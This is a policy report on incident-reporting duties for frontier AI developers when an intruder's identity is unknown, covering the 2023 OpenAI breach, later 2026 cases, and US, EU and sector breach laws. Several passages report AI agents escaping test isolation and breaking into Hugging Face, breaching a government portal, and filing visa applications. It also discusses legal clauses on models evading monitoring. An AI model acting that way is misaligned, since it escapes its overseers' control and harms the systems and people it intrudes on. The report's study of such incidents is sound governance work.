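# Incident reporting by frontier AI developers when the intruder's identity is uncertain

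## What is at stake when a developer does not know who broke in?

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Their unreleased research is valuable to competitors and governments, and people try to steal it. An intrusion happens when someone or something gets into a developer's systems, premises or data without authorisation. The company then has to decide whether to tell the authorities, often before it knows who the intruder was. Some reporting rules would make the duty to report depend on the company's own judgement of who the intruder was, and others would not. In 2023, that judgement seems to have decided whether OpenAI told the authorities about an intrusion.

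Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems in which OpenAI builds and houses its models. Executives told staff at an all-hands meeting that April and informed the board of directors, but they did not tell the FBI, other law enforcement or the public. The breach became public on 4 July 2024 through a New York Times article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The Times relied on two anonymous sources who knew about the incident. OpenAI has not disputed the broad account. A spokesperson told FOX Business, for *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024), that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying security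 issue".

OpenAI's executives did not announce the breach because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also judged that the breach did not endanger the country, since they took the hacker for someone acting privately who had "no known ties" to any foreign state. Press accounts have tended to merge these two reasons. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024), for example, uses both to explain why the company told neither the public nor the FBI. The Times kept them separate. It mentioned the failure to call the FBI directly after the executives' belief about the hacker, but did not quite say that one caused the other. FOX Business did make that link.

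A company can examine its own logs to find out whether customer records left its systems. The belief about the hacker's identity and loyalties is harder to check. The press accounts of July 2024 give no evidence for it, so an outsider cannot tell whether it rested on a confession, a technical trace or a guess.

Some employees were uneasy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. As the Times reported it, he argued that OpenAI's security would not have kept out a state. He did not claim that the executives had misidentified the hacker, and the Times did not report him demanding that OpenAI call the FBI.

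The chronology is less clear than most retellings suggest. Aschenbrenner told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written the memo the year before, that "a major security incident" followed a few weeks later, and that he then shared the memo with board members and received a formal warning for it. The Times took this to mean the early 2023 breach. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with that breach, and told the board, before Aschenbrenner joined. It also denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal in 2024. He maintains that the company named the memo as a major reason. If OpenAI's dates are right, he was probably describing a later incident about which little is public.

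### Attribution, notification and what there is to steal

Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an intrusion. Investigators make it at three levels: the machine the intruder used, the person or group operating it, and the sponsor, if any, on whose behalf they acted. An answer at one level can leave the others open. Investigators may find a server's address within hours without learning who rented it, or identify the intruder without finding a sponsor who paid them. The OpenAI executives believed that the intruder was a private individual with no sponsor. Their belief about the sponsor rested only on an absence of evidence. A finding of "no known ties" is only as reliable as the search behind it, and the company searched without the help of law enforcement.

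Notification is a report to a public authority, usually confidential, whereas public disclosure is an announcement to customers, investors or the general public. A company may have sound reasons to notify but not disclose, for instance while a security hole is still open or while police are watching a suspect. OpenAI did neither in 2023, though it briefed its staff and board.

A legal duty to notify needs a trigger, which is the fact or belief that brings the duty into force, and a deadline, which is counted from a starting point such as the discovery of the intrusion. If the trigger is a belief about the intruder's identity, the deadline does not start running until the company forms that belief, so a company that never forms it has no deadline to meet.

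What the intruder takes also matters. Discussions of AI security usually centre on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Nobody took weights from OpenAI in 2023, so the breach was minor compared with a theft of weights, but the forum held design knowledge, which is also valuable. A thief with the necessary chips and engineers can apply knowledge of how to train models better or more cheaply to later models, whereas stolen weights provide only one finished model.

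Design knowledge is also harder to guard than weights. RAND, a US research organisation, extended its earlier framework for securing weights to cover what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Weights can be kept in a few protected places, but insights are spread across code, documents, communications and people's heads. An internal messaging system is therefore close to the worst system for an intruder to reach, though few companies defend it as well as their training servers. Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the theft of that year's weights might matter little, but that the laboratories were already working out the algorithmic secrets on which later and far more powerful systems would depend.

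Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, was less alarmed. She told the Times in 2024 that the theft of the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society, though it might "accelerate something for a bad actor down the road". She was judging the models of mid-2024, so her answer is now dated, and even then she left open the possibility on which Aschenbrenner's case rests.

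### Who the intruder might be

A developer that finds traces of an intrusion may be dealing with a foreign intelligence service or a group working for one. In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that hackers with suspected links to China had tried to phish its employees, using deceptive messages to trick them into letting an attacker in. China's government has repeatedly denied such allegations (Fortune, 2024). The intruder could also be a criminal group, which might copy internal files and demand money for not publishing them, or a lone individual acting out of curiosity or for a reputation among other hackers. OpenAI's executives considered the 2023 intruder to be a lone individual of this kind.

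Rival companies are suspects too. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets. Forlini's *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (2026) collects the allegations, which are unproven. A rival may also use an insider. In March 2024 the Justice Department charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with moving AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies based in China. The intruder may also be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, as in the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI projects.

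Two cases from the autumn of 2026 deserve more room, because in both the developer did contact the authorities.

The first case concerns an insider. On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that sweeps rooms for bugs found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. Executives used the room to discuss unreleased research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI contacted the FBI and agreed with it on when to dismiss the suspect, an engineer named Abdulrahman Alfozan, so as not to disturb the investigation (Forlini, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, 2026). According to the FBI, a camera that OpenAI had installed after the discovery recorded him entering the room and looking behind the television on 5 October. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and the public learned of the arrest four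 days later. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had no indication that he took weights, source code or customer data (*Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

OpenAI had a name within days, but the sponsor, if there is one, remains in dispute. If OpenAI had waited to settle that question before calling the FBI, it still would not have called. Nine days after the arrest, prosecutors argued in a memo that Alfozan had "what appears to be considerable support from a foreign government". They noted that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for the flight his wife and son took out of the country, as Ortutay and Marcelo reported in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). Prosecutors also allege contacts with the Saudi royal family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug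 in office* (2026). The defence answers that the official is a relative by marriage, that the wife left because of her visa, and that Alfozan had bought his family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for a stay in Saudi Arabia during his paternity leave. He has pleaded not guilty to the single charge of intercepting oral communications, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), and nobody has charged him with spying for a state. By early December he was out on a $1 million bond that prosecutors wanted a judge to revoke, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

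A hidden microphone on the premises is plainly a crime with a culprit nearby, and a company might report it for that reason alone, whatever it thought about foreign governments. The comparison with 2023 therefore needs some care, even though in both cases discussions of technology were at risk and in neither did the company find that weights had been taken.

The other case involved security researchers who entered Anthropic's systems without an invitation. In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting team, told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under twelve hours. The agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relayed the Washington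 Post's reporting, the agents reached meeting records, salary details and staff chats about advanced models. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had got into limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems and had not accessed weights, model code or customer conversations with its models. Anthropic closed the route and told federal officials.

Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders who find and report security flaws. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules and did not fully disclose what it had done inside the systems, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. So the parties disagree about how far the intrusion was authorised even though everyone knows who did it. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity, and the company cut off access that same day, before Cathedral came forward. Such alerts look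 much the same whether a spy or a researcher triggers them, so a company relying on them alone would have had little basis for telling which it was.

These categories also overlap. Ding was an insider who allegedly served rivals, Alfozan is an insider whom prosecutors connect to a foreign government, and Cathedral's researchers used AI agents. A developer may correctly identify one category that an intruder belongs to and still miss the one that matters most to the authorities.

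### Three candidate rules

Lawmakers could write the duty to notify in three ways. The statutes that now cover frontier AI developers came after 2023, so each version can be applied to the OpenAI breach only hypothetically, but the facts are clear enough to do so.

Under an attribution-based rule, a developer must report a breach only if it believes the intruder is of a certain kind, typically an agent of a foreign state. Such a rule would not have required OpenAI to report its 2023 breach, because its executives believed the hacker was a private individual. The authorities lost little if that belief was true, but if it was false, the breach was a state intrusion that OpenAI had misattributed, and the rule would have given officials no reason to examine the evidence.

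An event-based rule requires a report based on what happened or what the intruder reached, whoever the intruder was. Whether such a rule would have required OpenAI to report the 2023 breach depends on which events it lists. A rule covering unauthorised access to internal systems, or the theft of confidential technical information, would have required a report as soon as OpenAI confirmed the breach. A rule covering only the theft of model weights or customer data would have required no report, because the hacker took neither. That is the same outcome as under the attribution-based rule.

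Under a two-part rule, the event triggers the report, and the intruder's suspected identity changes only the report's speed, recipient or content. With a suitably broad list of events, OpenAI would have had to notify an agency in 2023 and explain why it believed the hacker was a lone individual. That assessment might have given the company a longer deadline or sent the report to a civilian cyber agency instead of the FBI, but it would not have removed the duty to report. If signs of a foreign sponsor had turned up some months later, the company would have had to file a second report, on a shorter deadline, with an agency that already had the first.

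## What must frontier AI developers report today?

Laws written for frontier AI developers base reporting duties on what happened rather than who did it, so a developer that cannot name the intruder has the same duties as one that can. But these laws cover few events, mostly deaths, injuries and models that escape their developers' control, because legislators had dangerous models in mind. They barely cover theft from a developer. If an unknown intruder copied a company's weights and did nothing visible with them, the company would probably have to report it to the European Union's AI Office. Under US laws written for AI, it would not. Older breach laws, which mostly protect personal data, investors and critical services, might also require a report.

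### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a figure that only very large training runs reach. These developers must report a "critical safety incident". The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines that as any of four things:

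- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

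Only the clause on model weights clearly addresses intruders, and it applies only when the intrusion results in death or bodily injury, which excludes most thefts. If a thief copies the weights and runs them on servers abroad, the developer may know within a day exactly which files were taken and still not have to report the theft to California, because no one has yet been injured.

If the stolen copy later helps someone hurt people, the theft becomes reportable, and the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the connection. To discover it, the developer would have to link an injury, perhaps in another country, to a copy of the model it no longer controls. That investigation would be much like attribution, since someone would have to trace the model from the thief to the harm. The report could therefore still be delayed until the thief is identified, even though the trigger doesn't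 mention identity.

SB 53's clause on catastrophic risk could cover a theft of model weights only if a frontier model, rather than a person, carried it out. A catastrophic risk includes the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Intangible property counts, and a leading model's weights could plausibly be worth that much. But the loss has to come from a single incident in which the model itself gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

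The act's whistleblower chapter has a second, broader definition of "critical safety incident". It also includes access to weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property", which a theft arguably causes on its own. The chapter uses this definition to identify the "covered employees" it protects, meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. The definition creates no duty to report. A covered employee who told the state's Attorney General about a quiet theft would be protected only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company had broken the act's rules for developers. The act doesn't explain why only one of the definitions includes property.

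A developer must report a qualifying incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be a police force, within 24 hours. The office's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it need not include a field for the intruder's identity. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report, so if it reported an unknown thief and then found that a foreign intelligence service was responsible, SB 53 would not require it to report that finding.

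The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office may forward them to the federal government. Only the Attorney General can sue over a missed report. The penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents bypassed the controls isolating them during a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face. California officials said that this very public intrusion did not meet the mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the threshold. A quiet theft of weights would be much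 less conspicuous than any of those escapes.

SB 53 can indirectly create a wider duty to report. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company that promised in its framework to report every theft of weights, whether or not anyone was injured, would risk the penalty if it broke that promise, though California cannot require a company to make it.

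The Office of Emergency Services may also accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of a report to the state, if the federal standard is at least as strict. A future federal reporting scheme could replace California's for companies that choose it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Developers must report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the text quoted by IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, the form covers the same four items as California's, which do not include the intruder's identity. The state's attorney general enforces the act and can seek up to $1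 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private parties cannot sue under it.

The trigger is also a "critical safety incident", and Fischer and Presta describe the definition as essentially California's, so the same quiet theft falls outside it. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have made theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, reportable if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that wording, a developer could have had to report before anyone was hurt, and the intruder's identity would have mattered only as evidence of the risk. The 2026 amendments brought the act's key definitions closer to California's and removed the broader trigger.

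Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, with a 72-hour deadline and much the same definition of a reportable incident. Three states will then require reports from frontier developers, and the two newer laws will set shorter deadlines for reporting the same narrow set of events.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The article doesn't set a deadline in days. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls in this class. Providers must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

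The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A theft of model weights does not clearly fit this definition. The AI system has not malfunctioned, and the developer still has its own copy, so the best argument for reporting is that the theft seriously harms the developer's property. Fischer and Presta raise a similar doubt about the intrusion at Hugging Face. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines are not binding.

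The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, is much more specific. Companies sign it voluntarily and can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here, and Meta declined to sign.

That chapter sets the deadline for an initial report according to the type of incident:

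| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The term "(self-)exfiltration" covers both a model that copies itself out and an outsider who copies it. The five-day reporting deadline starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Suspecting that a causal link is reasonably likely is enough to require a report, even if nobody was injured.

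The Code also lets developers report an incident before they fully understand it. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the developer's response, but the root cause can follow later. The developer must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolution. A company that didn't know who took its weights could file on the fifth day and add what it learned in the updates.

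The same chapter also requires signatories to state which threat actors their security should withstand, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. That choice determines how well a company protects its weights, but it does not affect whether the company must report the loss of those weights.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But fines are based on the Act, and the Code is voluntary. A signatory that missed the five-day deadline after a theft could argue that the theft was not reportable under the Act's own definition. The Commission could point to its guidelines and the company's signature in response, and a court might have to decide.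 The Act also governs models placed on the EU market, so it may not cover weights stolen before a model's release.

The first dispute is already under way. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The Office appears willing to apply Article 55 to an intrusion that injured nobody, which would help it argue that developers must report stolen weights. But OpenAI's own agents carried out that intrusion, so a developer that an outsider had broken into could fairly say that its case was different.

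Even the Code would probably not have covered the 2023 breach. The hacker never reached the models, so it is hard to say that a model was involved. Neither the European list nor any of the American ones includes design knowledge as a separate item.

### The federal government in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), comes closest of the federal texts to the problem of stolen AI research. It declares a national policy of protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". But it contains no duty to report a theft, whoever commits it, so the word "adversaries" has no legal consequence here.

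The order creates a voluntary framework for new models. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on the model's capabilities for cyberattack and defence. It may then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order expressly rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. It also sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which AI companies may choose to join. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version amid worries about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, which may explain why this one relies on voluntary participation.

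The government's tone changed in October, after Anthropic told it that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on advanced AI, responded with a statement to the whole industry. They wrote that "SI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence) and called the process "not optional".

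The statement appears to have no legal force of its own. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the full text and notes that it left enforcement and penalties unclear. The statement cites no statute or regulation. The only instrument it mentions is a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, and officials cannot ordinarily impose a duty on private companies without authority from Congress. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

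Companies may comply anyway, since one of the task force's leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, another is a senior Pentagon official, and few developers would want a dispute with either. But the statement gives little guidance to a company deciding whether to report. It does not define an incident or specify whether "immediately" runs from the event, its discovery or the end of an internal inquiry. A theft of weights would naturally be read as involving a model, but a theft of messages about models might not. The statement does not mention the intruder's identity.

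At its October meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Pentagon, to build a more durable reporting system for AI developers. Stan says the system is meant to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. "Breaches" and "hacks" would cover the 2023 intrusion if the final terms kept those words. In November Michael discussed progress on national standards for developers, including standards for reporting safety incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes possible approaches but no adopted rule. The task force has until mid-February 2027, 120 days after its first meeting, to settle how the government should handle AI.

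On 16 October the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued voluntary practices for handling incidents that arise while developers train and evaluate AI agents. The practices include channels companies can use to share information with the agencies. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the document concentrates on "control incidents", in which an agent itself crosses its operator's limits, so it is less useful to a company that a human intruder has robbed.

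Hoefer also notes that companies may hesitate to report candidly, because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use an account of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Federal officials have sent mixed signals about that risk. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) reports that the task force has encouraged regulators not to crack down on companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the Justice Department told companies on 3 December that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI but would still prosecute misconduct.

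The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives the strongest protection to companies that volunteer information. It allows them to share technical signs of an attack with the government and protects them from liability for specified kinds of sharing. It expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

Congress has not yet created a reporting duty for frontier developers, though bills are pending, including the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Members of both parties introduced another in November that would establish a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The board could examine only the incidents it learned about, so its value for intrusions like the one in 2023 would depend on another rule that led to their disclosure.

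### What developers have promised

OpenAI made its first formal promises to the government on security and information sharing in July 2023, about three months after its executives told staff about the breach. It and six other companies agreed at the White House to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, including against insiders. They also agreed to work towards sharing information with governments and one another about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, but they did not promise to report thefts.

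OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, committing themselves to four layers of controls and audits. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". In October, the leaders of the White House AI task force treated it as part of the basis for a reporting obligation, but published accounts of its contents concern whether companies' internal controls work and whether companies find and fix problems quickly. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could write a reporting rule for its members, but the companies themselves would be writing it.

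Developers also report to one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's public description gives no deadlines or penalties, and the agreement does not commit members to report to any authority.

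The agreement could still help when the intruder is unknown. A group that tries one laboratory may well try another, and two companies that share what they know about the same server address or malicious code may learn more than either could alone. They would still lack an intelligence agency's knowledge of who rents such servers and for whom.

Developers' conduct has changed more than their formal promises. OpenAI called in the FBI over its bugged conference room, and Anthropic told federal officials about Cathedral. After one of its agents breached an Australian government statistics portal, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government. It later apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. The same reasoning supports reporting an intrusion before the intruder is identified, because attribution is often among the last things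 an investigation settles. These incidents are only the known cases, and they give little indication of how many remain unknown. Companies still decide for themselves which intrusions to report to the authorities.

### Two intrusions, instrument by instrument

The table applies each text to the 2023 breach, as if the text had been in force then, and to a theft of weights by an unknown intruder that has so far injured nobody. It assumes a large developer whose model is on the European market. None of the entries depends on who the intruder is believed to be.

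| Instrument | The 2023 breach | Theft of weights, intruder unknown |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | No report | No report unless death or injury results; then 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No report | No report unless death or injury results; then 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | No report | No report unless death or injury results; then 72 hours |
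| EU AI Act, Article 55, without the Code | Probably no report | Arguable; if reportable, "without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice, signatories only | Probably no report | Report to the AI Office within 5 days |
| Executive order of June 2026 | No duty | No duty |
| White House statement of October 2026 | Doubtful, since no model was clearly involved | Immediate report expected; no stated penalty |
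| Michael's reporting system, unfinished | Covered if "breaches" and "hacks" stay in its terms | Probably covered; no terms yet |
| Federal practices for AI agents, voluntary | No duty | No duty |
| FRONTIER Act and review board bill, pending | No effect unless enacted | No effect unless enacted |
| White House commitments of 2023 | No promise to report | No promise to report |
| White House accord of 2026 | No clear promise to report | No clear promise, though officials infer one |
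| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Possibly shared with other members | Probably shared with other members; no promise to tell an authority |

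## Do breach-reporting laws in other sectors ask who did it?

Most do not. Power companies, hospitals, defence contractors and firms that hold personal data generally have to report a breach based on its effect on their systems or data, whoever was behind it. The intruder's identity matters in a few rules for banks, nuclear plants and companies that handle government secrets, but even these do not let a victim wait indefinitely to find out who was responsible. Some require a report on suspicion alone, and the bank rule limits how long a bank can delay its report to look for a suspect.

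Several of these laws also apply to frontier AI developers because of the data they hold or the customers they serve. They cover some thefts that the AI-specific laws leave out.

### Critical infrastructure in the United States

The broadest US reporting duty will come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which will require companies to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) once its final rule takes effect. The statute, codified in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, gives a company 72 hours from the moment it "reasonably believes that the covered cyber incident has occurred", and CISA may not set a shorter deadline. As under an attribution-based rule, the duty depends on what the company believes, but the belief is about whether an incident occurred rather than who caused it.

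CISA's April 2024 draft of the detailed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, defines a reportable incident by its effects. A "substantial loss of confidentiality", for instance, counts "regardless of cause". The company must describe any unauthorised access whether the intrusion is "attributed or unattributed". It must also give identifying information for each actor it reasonably believes to be responsible, though this comes well down the list of required contents, after the malicious software and the security defences. Like everything else on the list, this information is required only if the company has it.

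CIRCIA requires a company to supplement its report promptly whenever "substantial new or different information" becomes available, which under the draft rule includes any required information missing from the first report. Because the culprit's identity is required information, a company that reported an unknown intruder and then traced the intrusion to a foreign intelligence service would have to report that too. The duty ends once the company tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved, so a company that discovered the sponsor a year later would probably not have to report it. California's SB 53, by comparison, only permits a developer to amend its report.

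The draft would also make companies keep their evidence for at least two years after their last required report. The evidence includes logs, malware samples, messages exchanged with the intruder and any forensic reports. Officials could then check a company's attribution against the original data, which nobody outside OpenAI has been able to do for the 2023 breach.

Identity affects CIRCIA's scope in two other ways. First, when CISA decides which kinds of company to cover, it must consider how likely a malicious actor, "including a foreign country", is to target them. Congress thus requires the regulator to consider foreign states in advance, for whole classes of company, instead of requiring each victim to do so after a breach. Second, the law excludes lawful government activity and incidents that someone causes in good faith "in response to a specific request by the owner or operator".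 A company can rarely rely on either exclusion without knowing who the intruder was. Even then there may be a dispute, as there was over Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems, because it is unclear whether a standing bug bounty programme counts as a specific request.

CIRCIA does not yet bind any private company. Mascellino (2026) reported on 10 November, in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, that the final rule had been under White House review since 1 October and that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. CISA had already missed an October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), lawyers at Covington & Burling, wrote in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that the review can take up to 90 days, which would take it to the end of December.

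Whether the rule will cover frontier AI developers depends on its final wording. The U.S. Code limits the law to companies in a critical infrastructure sector. The 16 sectors include information technology but not artificial intelligence. The draft rule covers every company in those sectors that is too big to count as a small business. It also covers companies of any size that meet certain criteria, such as knowingly supplying information technology to the federal government. The largest American developers would probably qualify on both grounds.

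Companies have lobbied against the size test. At CISA's town halls in June 2026, many participants wanted the agency to drop it altogether, according to Fein and colleagues. CISA made no promise but repeatedly asked for suggested wording. Without the size test, a developer with no government customers could fall outside the rule unless it met another technology criterion, such as selling software that runs with elevated privileges, which some AI agents might do.

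For developers that the rule does cover, the draft applies to much more than model weights. Fein and colleagues note that an incident counts even if the affected systems are not themselves critical infrastructure, so an internal messaging system would be included. It is less clear whether copying details from one staff forum, as in the OpenAI breach, would be a "substantial" loss of confidentiality. Under the statute, CISA must consider the "type, volume, and sensitivity of the data", and unreleased research is sensitive even in small volumes. A company could still argue that the loss was not substantial, and it would have an incentive to. Several town hall participants complained that the draft would flood CISA with reports of little value, and if CISA narrows the rule in response, it could exclude such a breach.

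A company that stayed silent would run some risk of discovery. Under the draft, CISA may demand information when it has reason to believe that a company failed to report, and it can base that belief on press reports. If the company does not answer adequately, CISA can issue a subpoena. If CISA had had these powers in July 2024, it could have questioned OpenAI on the basis of the New York Times article alone.

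In return, companies get some protection. Fein and colleagues list exemption from freedom of information requests, preservation of legal privilege and a bar on regulators using a report's contents against the company. CISA must pass the information in a report to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours of receiving it. A developer could therefore report an intrusion without first deciding whether it was a matter for counterintelligence.

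CISA has also been changing its voluntary reporting form. Mascellino writes that the version announced on 9 November includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and describes the intruder's activity using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. CISA expects better data to help it connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. Reports from victims who have no idea who attacked them are useful for this, since a pattern across several companies may be the first sign that one group was behind all the incidents.

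### Europe's staged notices

The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers 18 sectors from energy to digital infrastructure, lets a company start reporting with very little information. Article 23 applies to any incident with "a significant impact on the provision of their services", meaning one that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others. After becoming aware of the incident, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within a month of that notification.

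The early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the company suspects that "unlawful or malicious acts" caused the incident. This distinguishes an attack from a power cut or a botched update, but the company doesn't have to say anything more about blame at that point. The 72-hour notification adds an assessment of severity and any technical traces of the attack. The final report must cover "the type of threat or root cause" that probably set off the incident. A company could meet this requirement with a category of intruder or an unpatched server, and it is never required to name anyone.

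Under NIS2, the national response team should also reply to a company's report within 24 hours where possible. If the incident looks criminal, the team must advise the company on how to report it to the police. The company therefore gets advice when it may know only that someone got in.

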